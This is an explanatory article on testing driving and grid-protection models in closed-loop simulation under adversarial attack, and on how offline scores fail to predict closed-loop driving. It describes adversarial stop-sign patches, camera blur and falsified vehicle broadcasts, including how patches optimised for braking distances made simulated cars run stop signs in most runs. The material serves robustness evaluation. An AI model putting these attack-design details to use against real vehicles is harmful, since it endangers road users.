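# Testing deployed machine-learning models under live attack in closed-loop simulation

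## What does it mean to test a model in the loop while it is under attack?

Closed-loop testing under attack evaluates a machine-learning model that controls or protects a physical system, such as a car, a robot arm or a power grid. The tester runs the trained model inside a simulator, lets its outputs drive the simulated system, and interferes while the model runs. The tester then judges the result by the state of the system at the end, such as whether the car stopped at the line or the circuit breaker opened in time.

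The interference is usually an adversarial attack, a change to the model's input designed to make the model err. The standard example is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that keeps a camera system from recognising a road sign. Researchers can measure such an attack at two levels. The component-level success rate is how often the model itself errs, for instance the share of video frames in which it misses the sign. The system-level violation rate is the share of runs that end in harm, such as a collision or a missed stop. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, found that only about a quarter of the works measured anything at the system level. The two rates can differ greatly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, reproduced patches with component-level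 success rates of up to 71%, but none of them made the simulated car run the stop sign.

### The loop

A closed-loop test repeats four steps. The simulated world produces an observation, such as a camera image and a speed reading. The model and the software around it compute an action. The simulator applies that action to the vehicle or machine. The world then advances by a small time step, and the next observation comes from the resulting state.

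Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, a study of camera attacks on self-driving agents, write the model's part of this as $y_t = A(x_t)$. Here $x_t$ is everything the sensors deliver at time $t$, $A$ is the driving system, and $y_t$ is the steering, throttle and brake. An attack is a function $\Psi$ that alters the camera images within $x_t$, so that the car acts on $A(\Psi(x_t))$ instead. The simulator supplies the other half of the loop. If $s_t$ is the state of the world, then

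$$x_t = h(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, y_t),$$

where $h$ stands for the sensors and $f$ for the physics. One wrong steering command changes $s_{t+1}$ and therefore $x_{t+1}$, and the car now has to deal with a view that it would never have met otherwise. It may recover on the next frame. It may also drift further out.

An offline, or open-loop, test removes $f$ and takes its observations from a recording. The tester can alter each observation and score each answer, but the answers do not affect later observations.

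A traffic simulation by Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, makes the loss concrete. Vehicles in it broadcast their position and motion by radio, and some of them lie. In one recorded sequence a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. Vehicle A acted on the report and began to move. A's next broadcast described that movement truthfully, and about a second after the original lie vehicle B pulled away from rest in response. Every command that B followed in that stretch came from A's honest messages. Some datasets add the attacks afterwards, by editing saved messages. That would put the lie into the log, but A would not have moved and B would have had nothing to react to. (The software that reacts here is a set of driving-safety applications, not a neural network. The argument is the same for either.)

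### What "deployed" means

In these tests, a deployed model is one that runs as it would in use. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed during the run. The model runs with the real surrounding software and, where possible, on the hardware it will use.

The software around a model can compensate for the model's mistakes or add its own. In the pipeline that Wang and colleagues used, an object detector's output passes to a tracker, then to a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system, and then to the controllers for speed and steering. A test of the detector alone leaves out these three later stages, which could compensate for its errors.

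In much of the published work, "deployed" refers more to how a model runs than to who uses it. Sahu and colleagues attacked two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which are research models that their makers trained and released to the public, and no car on sale runs on either of them.

### The parts of a testbed

A testbed consists of the simulator, the model under test, an attack injector, a clock and a logger.

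The simulator holds the true state of the simulated world and produces the sensor readings. Driving researchers often use CARLA, an open-source simulator of city streets. A software bridge carries sensor data to the model under test and returns the model's commands to the simulator. In PASS, a testbed built by Shen and colleagues, a tester can also attack at the bridge by registering a function that alters the data passing through it.

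The injector controls what the attack changes and when. Before each run of the traffic simulation by Gaber and colleagues, it loads a plan that names the attacking vehicles, the kind of false information each one sends, and the periods when each is active, called attack windows. Because the plan is a file, the tester can repeat the attack exactly or run the same traffic without it. The run without the attack is called the benign run, and the attacked run is hard to interpret without it for comparison.

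The clock determines how much simulated time passes while the model computes. Sahu and colleagues advance the simulation in 0.05-second steps and pause it after each one until the agent responds, which keeps the runs orderly but gives the agent unlimited time to compute.

The logger is the part most easily neglected. It has to record what was true separately from what the model received, or nobody can later tell whether a failure came from a false input or a bad decision. Gaber and colleagues record each vehicle's physical speed alongside the speed it advertised, and give every message an identifier that links its sending to its arrival. In *AI Sandboxes*, a framework for judging evidence from test environments, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out that a small omission can undo a result. For example, a complete record of contact forces cannot support a claim about safe contact if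 the sensor's calibration file is missing.

### Where the attack enters

An attack can enter the loop at four places. Everything upstream of the entry point drops out of the test.

The first place to introduce an attack is the simulated scene. The tester puts a patterned sign or an oddly shaped object into the three-dimensional world, and the simulator renders it through the virtual camera. The attack then has to work at changing distances and angles and in changing light, as it would on a road, but the test relies heavily on the renderer.

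The tester can also alter the sensor data after the simulator has produced it, as Sahu and colleagues do. One of their attacks imitates the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser by blurring the frames, without simulating the sound or the stabiliser. The results show how the agent drives on blurred images, but not whether anyone at the roadside could produce that blur. They leave the lidar and the other sensors untouched, so the test isolates the agent's dependence on its cameras.

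The third place to attack is the messages passed between modules inside one machine or between machines. Inside a machine, an intruder who controls one module can send false data to the rest. Gaber and colleagues falsify a message before the sender transmits it, then pass it through a simulated radio network, so a false message can be lost before it does any harm, as it could be on a real network.

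The last option is to simulate the attack at the model's own output. In their stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues filmed printed signs on a real road instead of rendering the patch. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each band of distance, from 45 metres down to 4. In the simulator, they took the true detection and dropped it at the measured miss rate. This brings real camera footage into the test, which is a gain, but the detector never runs in the loop. The method also treats misses in different frames as independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real misses probably come in streaks, and trackers respond to streaks. At a miss rate of 60%, forty independent misses in a row have a probability of roughly one in a billion. A patch that works steadily from one angle might cause forty misses in a row, and this method would not reveal it.

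Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that an attack has to cross. The first is between something a person can do in the world, such as placing a sticker or aiming a laser, and a change in the model's input. The second is between the model's error and a change in what the vehicle does. A simulation tests both gaps only when the attack enters through the scene. With the other three entry points, it tests the second gap, and researchers either assume the first can be crossed or rely on measurements made elsewhere. Among the attacks in the survey, 63% changed the physical surroundings, about 28% targeted the sensors, and only 11% needed access to the vehicle's software.

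### Attacks, faults and noise

A blurred camera frame can look the same whether it comes from noise, a fault or an attack. A bump in the road is ordinary noise, part of the variation that is always present. A broken stabiliser is a fault, which has a cause but no purpose. If somebody is aiming sound at the stabiliser, that is an attack.

An attacker looks for the timing, place and shape of disturbance that will do the most damage within their reach. Noise and faults occur without regard to the damage they do, so a tester can draw them at random and report the average harm, but that average can be far below the harm an attacker could cause. This is why Singh and colleagues list using convenient faults instead of credible adversaries as one of the ways a test goes wrong.

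Noise also sets the baseline failure rate. In Wang and colleagues' footage, the widely used detector YOLOv3 found a clean stop sign in only 80% of frames at 20 to 25 metres. Without a benign run, a tester would attribute those misses to the patch too. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, points out that accidental and deliberate errors can travel the same path from observation to action, so anyone diagnosing a failure has to separate the two from the start.

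Published tests do not always distinguish attacks from faults. Sahu and colleagues apply blur to every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, regardless of what is on the road. The blur represents something an attacker could do, but as a test input it behaves much like a fault with an adjustable frequency. An attacker who chose when to apply it might do more damage with fewer blurred frames.

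### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can change, and wants. Researchers divide attackers' knowledge into three grades. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights. A grey-box attacker lacks some of this knowledge, typically the weights, and a black-box attacker has no access to the internals. Two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed assumed a white box, and only 9% assumed a black box. The attackers' goals in the survey range from causing collisions and traffic violations to leaving the car stuck, for example in front of a nonexistent obstacle.

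How to read a result depends on these assumptions. A failed white-box attack is fairly good evidence that the system is robust, provided the attacker tried hard. A failed black-box attack is weaker evidence, because a better-informed attacker may still succeed. Sahu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot query the agent and wants only to disrupt it, so the damage they report comes from a weak opponent. Gaber and colleagues assume an opponent that is stronger in numbers, with 374 of their 1,870 vehicles (one in five) acting as attackers. They also switch off message security, but this helps the attackers less than it might seem, because cryptography can confirm who sent a message without confirming that the message is true.

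### Software, hardware and vehicles in the loop

The word "loop" also appears in three terms for how much of the real system takes part.

Software-in-the-loop testing runs the real software against a simulated world, usually on an ordinary computer. It exposes faults in how the modules interact, but it cannot show what the software's timing will be in a vehicle, because a desktop computer does not slow down or interrupt its work the way a vehicle's small processor does.

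Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which predates the current work on neural networks, connects real computing or control hardware to a simulated world. *A Real-Time Testbed Environment for Cyber-Physical Security on the Power Grid* (Koutsandria, Gentz and colleagues, 2015) describes a Siemens industrial controller connected to a simulated power system over a real network. The controller requested readings, such as the current in a line, ran its protection logic, and sent back commands, such as one to open a breaker. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, copied the traffic to a database, where an intrusion detector compared the messages with the physical data. The detector used rules, but a learned one could take its place. Singh and colleagues warn that a result obtained with a real controller does not validate the simulated plant. They also note that a late command, which would only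 spoil the results of a pure simulation, can reach a powered motor in a hardware test, so the rig needs an emergency stop that does not depend on the model.

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a whole vehicle takes part while the simulator supplies some of its surroundings. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that covers all three kinds of in-the-loop testing and includes two small laboratory vehicles and five commercial cars. The platform can also include a human driver and count how often the driver takes over. The paper's short description of the platform reports no attack results.

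### One run, from 45 metres to the line

The example below follows a vehicle through a single approach to a stop sign to show how the pieces work together. The numbers come from Wang and colleagues, but combining them this way is only an illustration.

A simulated car drives at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, towards a stop line 45 metres away. A stop sign with a patch on it stands at the line. The car's camera takes 20 frames a second, so the car travels 67 centimetres between frames. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 15 metres to stop. Its detector reliably detects a clean sign within about 25 metres. Its tracker registers an object after four detections in a row and drops it after forty misses in a row.

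The attack window is open from the beginning because the patch is always on the sign. The attack onset, when the patch first changes an output, comes later because the detector would mostly miss even a clean sign beyond about 25 metres.

That leaves 10 metres, or about 15 frames, to decide the outcome. Suppose the patch hides the sign in nine of them, a component-level success rate of 60%. If four of the six detections are consecutive, the tracker registers the sign, the remaining misses are too few to erase the track, and the planner stops the car in time. If the detections come in ones and twos, the tracker registers nothing and the car passes the 15-metre mark at full speed. If the patch then stops working at close range and the tracker registers the sign at 12 metres, the car brakes as hard as it can, crosses the line at 6 metres per second, and stops 3 metres beyond it. The time-to-hazard,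 measured from the start of the run to the crossing, is 3.7 seconds if computing takes no time.

The success rate is the same in both cases up to the 15-metre mark. Even the first car could lose the sign if its tracker used Apollo's settings, under which, according to Wang and colleagues, the tracker drops an object after six missed detections.

| Step | What the logger keeps | Does an offline test have it? |
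|---|---|---|
| Observation | Image, capture time, true distance and speed | Only for the drive someone recorded |
| Detection | Whether the detector found the sign, with and without the patch | Yes |
| Tracking | Whether a track exists, current run of misses | Only if the tester adds the tracker |
| Decision | Planned stop, brake command, time at which it was ready | It can compute a command, which then has no effect |
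| Motion | Actual deceleration, distance left to the line | No |
| Outcome | Stopped or not, metres past the line, time-to-hazard | No |

A careful offline tester can narrow the gap. Some researchers report the best success rate over a stretch of consecutive frames, which comes closer to what a tracker responds to. But the recording still fixes the speed, and the speed determines what the camera receives. Wang and colleagues derive this from the geometry of a simple camera. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears with size $s = Lf/D$, where $f$ is the focal length. For a car moving at constant speed $v$ with $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames per unit of apparent size is

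$$\frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}.$$

A car moving at half the speed captures twice as many frames of the sign at each size in the image, so the detector and the patch each get twice as many chances to succeed. In the loop, the car's speed depends on whether the detector has already found the sign.

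## How well do offline scores predict behaviour in the loop?

Even without an attack, a model can match a recorded driver's actions almost perfectly in offline tests and still drive badly in closed loop. A tester who does not know how large this gap normally is will blame some of it on the attack. Most of the evidence comes from driving, where researchers train networks to imitate a human or automated driver and then compare each network's offline and closed-loop results.

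### How small errors compound

A model that learns by imitation trains on the situations an expert encountered. In the loop, a slight drift to the right gives the model a view of the road that the expert, who stayed in lane, may never have recorded. The model is more likely to err on that view, and the next view may be even less like the training data. Researchers call the change in inputs distribution shift and the growth of the error compounding error.

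Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as follows. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the model $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ in the states that the expert visits. This is an offline error rate. The task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. Then

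$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

To see where the square comes from, suppose the error rate is the same at every step. The chance that the model has made its first mistake by step $t$ is then at most $t\epsilon$. Nobody has measured how the model behaves after that mistake, so we assume the worst, a loss of 1 at every remaining step. Adding up $t\epsilon$ over all $T$ steps gives roughly $T^2\epsilon/2$, which is within the bound. On some tasks the total loss does grow with the square of $T$, so no proof can give a slower-growing bound that holds for every task.

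Growth is only linear under two further conditions. Ross and colleagues show that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon,$$

but here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the model itself reaches. The new quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. An ordinary offline test provides neither number. It measures errors in the expert's states, and it never finds out what a wrong action costs. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, deals with the first problem by letting the model drive, asking the expert what it should have done in the places it reached, and retraining on the answers.

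Two vehicles with the same offline accuracy can behave very differently in the loop if one recovers from errors and the other doesn't. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through 100 steps (five seconds at 20 frames a second) without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If each error spoils three steps before the vehicle recovers, a run of 100 steps contains about three bad ones on average. If the vehicle never recovers, every step from the first error onwards is bad, and the expected number is about 37. Over only 10 steps, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.5, which a tester could hardly tell apart. Making the run ten times longer multiplies the expected number of bad steps by ten for the first vehicle and by about seventy for the second.

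Errors in imitating an expert can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as in steering. With discrete actions, such as choosing the next word or a chess move, the error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) showed that in some settings a suitable training loss removes the dependence on length. With continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the error in execution can be exponentially larger than the error on the expert's data, even when the expert is smooth and the system damps out disturbances on its own. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the recordings, each with an expert whose behaviour would destabilise the other system. Any learner that imitates the expert well therefore destabilises one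 of them. In the paper's simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually worked better than every learned policy.

That is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid it. Compounding is limited if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of states. Policies that commit to several actions before taking a new observation also did better in the simulation, as did policies with richer randomness. So the theory shows that an offline error rate, however low, cannot rule out a car drifting off the road, though it does not predict that a given car will.

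### Matching the driver and driving well

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks in CARLA to predict an automated expert's steering angle, varying the training data, network depth and training procedure. The expert supplied the throttle and brake. Each network then drove 25 navigation trials in a town it had not seen, and the researchers compared its success rate with its steering error on recordings. They kept only the half of the networks with the better offline scores, because the worst networks are easy to reject anyway.

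The correlation between mean squared steering error and success was only 0.39 in absolute value. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances and recoveries by the expert driver, and reached 0.77 with images from two side-facing cameras as well as the front one. We would expect this from the compounding argument, because a side-facing camera shows roughly what the model would see after turning the wrong way.

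Changing the metric also helped, though less. Counting only whether the network steered left, right or straight raised the correlation to 0.65, from 0.61 for plain absolute error. Weighting errors by speed or accumulating them over several frames brought no improvement over absolute error, although both should have captured a car's drift from its path.

Two of the networks had similar steering errors. One crashed in every trial, and the other completed most of them. The bad one made a large, brief mistake in a turn, which disappeared in an average over thousands of frames. In another comparison, adding disturbances to the training data of a single-camera network raised its error in the new town slightly, from 0.0066 to 0.0077, while its success rate went from 4% to 20%. (With 25 trials, that is one success against five, so it is only an illustration.)

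Codevilla and colleagues also tested how well offline scores identify the best version in a small group, which is the choice a developer faces. The version with the lowest mean squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 cases. The version with the fewest frames in which the error exceeded a tenth of the correct steering angle was the best driver in 10 of 12.

A later test moved from ordinary driving to emergencies. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroNCAP*, first presented in 2024, built a simulator from real recordings using neural radiance fields, which are networks that learn a scene well enough to render it from new positions. They placed another vehicle on a collision course, about four seconds from impact, and let the model under test respond. The other vehicle was stationary in the lane, approaching head-on, or crossing from the side. The score is 5 for avoiding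 the crash and otherwise

$$4\cdot\max(0,\,1-v_i/v_r),$$

where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ the impact speed if the car had done nothing.

The models were UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners, which are networks that turn camera images into a planned path. Both had good offline results on nuScenes, a widely used set of urban recordings. *Neural Rendering for Safety-critical Autonomous Driving Simulation*, a workshop version of the work by Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, reports 100 runs of each of 20 scenarios. As released, UniAD crashed in 69% of the runs and VAD in 93%. Without a correction step that adjusts its planned path to avoid predicted obstacles, UniAD crashed in 89%.

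The planners had usually detected the other vehicle but failed to act on it. The researchers demonstrated this with a crude rule that used the planners' own detections and braked for anything less than two seconds ahead. With this rule, the car hit the stationary vehicle in fewer than 10% of runs, against 88% for uncorrected UniAD and 96% for VAD, though it crashed every time in the head-on and side scenarios. An offline test of detection would have scored the planners well on these scenes.

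Closing the loop accounts for only part of this failure. The closed-loop test was also harder than the offline one, which used nuScenes recordings that contain no collisions. The renderer is a less likely cause, because the researchers checked that replacing real images with rendered ones did not harm the planners' offline performance.

### Offline metrics that score consequences

Offline tests are far faster than closed-loop tests and give practically the same result every time. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours per model, and that the same model's score can differ by about 5 points out of 100 between runs. Offline tests also give every model the same inputs, whereas in a closed loop the inputs differ once two models have driven to different places.

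Older offline metrics predicted behaviour in the loop poorly, largely because they measured the distance between the planned path and the path the human took. A planner that passes a parked van on the opposite side from the human scores badly even if both sides are fine, while one that merely continues the current motion scores well because most driving is like that. Wang, Jiang and colleagues note that a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best methods on nuScenes.

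NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, scores what would happen if the car followed the plan. The model receives one recorded moment and plans four seconds ahead. A simple simulation moves the car along that plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ stands for causing no collision and $DAC$ for staying on the drivable surface. Failing either can reduce the whole score to zero. The rest of the score averages time-to-collision, comfort and progress along the route.

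To find out whether this predicts driving, Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published results for planners with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. The NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight planners. Distance to the human's path had a reported correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, where −1 would be ideal because smaller errors are better. The seven pairs of values printed in the paper give −0.14 instead, but neither figure can be distinguished from zero in so small a sample.

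The high correlation of 0.90 depends heavily on the weakest planners. Among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation in the same data is 0.6. The metric is much better at telling good planners from poor ones than at distinguishing between good ones.

SafeDrive shows the clearest mismatch between offline and closed-loop results. It scored highest of the eight planners on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, and ranked third on NAVSIM, but only fifth in the loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds barely lowers a planner's NAVSIM score, but over a whole route it can make the planner miss a green light, wait through the red, collect a penalty for slowness and finally run out of time. The correlations are consistent with this explanation, since progress predicted closed-loop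 results much better (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45). However, the collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, so they barely distinguished the planners.

The recorded traffic also distorts the score in the other direction. If a planner cuts in front of another car, that car continues along its recorded path. In a simulator with reactive traffic, it might brake or swerve, and another vehicle might hit it.

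NAVSIM's second version, from 2025, uses a method called pseudo-simulation to cover some of the states that a recording misses. It adds views rendered in advance from positions near the human driver's path and also scores the model's plans from those positions. The added views resemble those from the side-facing cameras that helped Codevilla and colleagues. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of driving models' failures at turns, points out that the model still never receives a view that its own plan produced.

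*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found a weaker relationship between offline and closed-loop results than earlier studies had. Its proposed metric, which accounts for the model's uncertainty where it lacks relevant training data, improved the correlation by more than 13%. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, at three offline levels and then had them drive. The rank correlation between offline scores and driving performance was 0.66 for recognising what is in the scene, 0.60 for putting the scene together, and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning, even though the reasoning questions most resemble driving decisions.

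### BridgeSim: what happens after four seconds

NAVSIM scores only four seconds of driving. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) examines how well those scores hold over longer drives. It takes planners trained elsewhere and runs them all in one simulator, with the same camera positions, vehicle physics and low-level controllers. Its main set of 421 scenarios comes from NAVSIM's hard test set.

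They divide the gap between offline and closed-loop results into two parts. The first is a shift in observations, since the new simulator's images look different from those the planner trained on. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward for driving, this part is

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}} = J(\pi^{\text{source}}) - J(\pi^{\text{target}}),$$

where the planner is the same in both terms and only the appearance of the world changes. This differs from the shift in compounding error, because it would be there even if the car never left the expert's path. To isolate it, the researchers kept the drive fixed and swapped the images. The planned paths became much worse, but a learned correction to the network's internal features recovered most of the loss.

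They call the second part objective mismatch. A planner produces a plan of $H$ steps, but a car in the loop carries out only the first $k$ before looking again and replanning. Over a simulation of $T$ steps, its expected reward is

$$J_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{c=0}^{T/k-1}\gamma^{ck}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{i}\,r(s_{ck+i},a_{ck+i})\right].$$

Here $c$ counts the rounds of planning, $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. Offline training in effect sets $k=H$, as if the car would follow each plan to its end without looking. The mismatch is then

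$$\Delta_{\text{obj}} = J_{k^*}(\pi_{\text{CL}}) - J_{H}(\pi_{\text{OL}}),$$

the difference between a planner optimised for the closed loop, replanning at the best interval $k^*$, and one optimised offline.

The experiment compared two ways of choosing among each planner's usual candidate paths, using either the planner's own learned scoring or the true score from the simulator. This is narrower than the formula, since the experiment did not include a second planner trained for the closed loop. The difference between the two ways of choosing widened as soon as the simulation ran longer than the plan.

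They then compared each planner's offline score over four seconds with its closed-loop score over 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The offline score still had predictive value at four seconds, the length of the plan, but the correlation fell rapidly beyond that, as it would if errors compounded. The exact rate of decline is less certain, because the correlation is based on five planners and a change in one planner's rank could alter it substantially.

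The scores below show how much was lost. Each is the share of the route completed multiplied by average driving quality, on a scale of 100. In the eight-second runs with replayed traffic, a human driver's path scored 91.1.

| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 | 45.3 | 38.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 | 31.9 | 28.2 |
| RAP | 52.1 | 60.0 | 51.8 |
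| DiffusionDrive, adapted | 67.8 | 62.7 | 55.0 |
| DiffusionDriveV2, adapted | 61.5 | 54.0 | 47.6 |
| RAP, adapted | 80.9 | 79.1 | 65.9 |

DiffusionDriveV2 is DiffusionDrive with further training to increase an offline reward. It scores higher than the original on NAVSIM but does considerably worse in the loop under all three kinds of traffic, so a team choosing between the two by offline score would have picked the worse model for closed-loop driving.

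Zhao and colleagues argue that the planners' main problem is that they don't allow for other road users' reactions. Their results only partly support this, because all three unadapted planners scored slightly higher when the traffic reacted than when it replayed a recording. If both sets of runs used the same settings, this is probably because reactive drivers brake for a car that has strayed, while recorded ones drive on. That would suggest the planners' own accumulated errors are the larger problem.

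The adapted planners in the table use the image correction and a new way of choosing between candidate paths, with no retraining of the planner itself. It estimates the value of a path $\mathbf{a}_t$ as

$$\hat{Q}(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) = R_k(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) + \gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+k})] - \gamma^H\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+H})],$$

where $R_k$ is the reward over the steps the car will carry out before replanning and $V$ is the expected reward from a state onwards. The last term removes everything beyond the end of the plan, where the prediction is unreliable. The car also keeps its old plan unless a new one is strictly better, which stops it from dithering between the two.

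The improvements are large, up to 32 points with replayed traffic. However, the method assumes an accurate map and knowledge of the surrounding vehicles' speeds, and it rates paths by much the same rules as the benchmark. It also made the ride rougher with replayed traffic, lowering one of RAP's two comfort scores from 93 to 46. The result is good evidence that the planners had better paths available and chose badly, but weaker evidence that a real car could improve as much with this method.

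### When to trust an offline ranking

An offline ranking is most reliable when the models come from the same architecture family. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite work by a team at Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found that closed-loop failures fell predictably as offline loss fell within one family, but that this relationship did not hold across families. Even within a family, the closed-loop ranking can differ from the offline one if a model was trained directly on the offline score, as DiffusionDriveV2 was.

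The size of the gap between two offline scores also matters. In the comparison of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, three pairs of planners ranked in opposite orders on the two benchmarks, all within 3 NAVSIM points of each other. Eight planners are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason not to choose between two leading models on a half-point difference. Offline scores also predict behaviour in the loop better when the metric measures the consequences of a planner's actions rather than their resemblance to a human's, and when the test data include positions away from the expert's path.

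The length of the task also affects how well offline scores predict closed-loop behaviour. They are more reliable when the model's plan covers most of the period that matters, or when the system recovers quickly from a mistake. A tester can check recovery with a few closed-loop runs that start slightly off course. Without that check, a good score over four seconds is poor evidence about a ten-minute drive. Latency makes offline scores less reliable, because traffic keeps moving while the model computes, whereas an offline test pauses the recording until the model responds. An attack reduces their reliability further, since it can push the model into states that are missing from the recordings.

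Closed-loop scores are also flawed, so a disagreement does not always mean the offline score is wrong. In Codevilla and colleagues' study, two closed-loop measures, the share of the route completed and the distance between infractions, correlated at only 0.44. One planner, Hydra-NeXt, scores 66 or 74 on Bench2Drive depending on how the tester handles slow driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of Bench2Drive's protocol, adds that earlier work had not examined whether the benchmark's comfort check still measures what it was calibrated for when used in a closed loop. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. Because closed-loop scores vary by about 5 points between runs, each model also needs several runs before its closed-loop result can be trusted over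 the offline one.

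## When does fooling the model harm the whole system?

A tracker, a planner and a controller usually sit between the model and the wheels, so an attack that fools the model most of the time can leave the driving unchanged, while another with almost the same success rate can make the car cross the stop line. Wang and colleagues report both outcomes in their stop-sign study.

### Why the patched signs still stopped the car

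Wang and colleagues tested three published patch attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four object detectors. Nobody had released code for the attacks, so the researchers rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed the SIB signs from images that its creators supplied. The rebuilt RP2 patch fooled its detector 61.0% of the time outdoors, compared with 63.5% in the original paper, so poor reproduction of the attacks probably doesn't explain the results. A possible exception is SIB, which barely affected the Faster R-CNN detector, perhaps because the researchers used a differently trained version.

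The simulated car approached each sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed, from slightly different starting positions. Wang and colleagues recorded no violations for any attack, though ten runs per speed are too few to rule out occasional violations.

The component-level success rates overstate the patches' effect. Each rate averages results over nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres, and it counts every frame in which the detector missed the sign, even if it would also have missed a clean one. The middle column below gives the same average for the study's clean signs.

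| Attack and detector | Missed with the patch | Missed without it | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| SIB on YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

The patch with the highest success rate raised the miss rate by only five percentage points on a detector that could not detect even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

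The other reason for the zeros is that a car travelling at 30 mph does not have to start braking until it is about 15 metres from the sign. Between 20 and 15 metres away, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker had registered the sign by then, and a few scattered misses did not make it drop the sign. The patches worked best at longer distances, where the car did not yet need to detect the sign.

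### Aiming at the braking point

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with the whole car in mind. They optimised each patch for the sign sizes that an approaching camera captures most often, and only for the distances that affect the outcome. These distances run from the braking distance out to the point where the detector starts to find a clean sign.

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The original patches scored 0% in every cell of the table below. Empty cells mark speeds the researchers left out because the car did not reliably stop even for a clean sign.

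| Redesigned attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 100% | | |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

Faster cars did worse because they have to decide from further away, where the patches are stronger. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to stop, and the redesigned FTE patch hid the sign from YOLOv5 in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph it needs only about 10 metres. Between 10 and 15 metres the same patch hid the sign in just 4% of frames, and the car always stopped. (The 10% in the table came after a further adjustment to the patch.)

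An attack's overall success rate is a poor guide to whether it will cause violations. When only the sign sizes were changed, RP2's overall rate on YOLOv2 rose from 71.2% to 74.2%, a difference easily dismissed as noise, but violations at 25 mph rose from none in ten runs to nine. The success rate within the critical distances rose much more than the overall rate, from 33% to 55%.

The older FTE patch sometimes worked when Wang and colleagues varied the car's tracker and braking settings instead of the patch. They tested it on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking strengths. It failed under all three tracker settings when the car braked hard, at 6 m/s². When the car braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², the patch caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's six-miss tracker setting and in 50% with the five-miss setting of Autoware, another open driving system. Averaged over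 all six combinations, the older patch succeeded in 18% of runs and the redesigned one in 98%.

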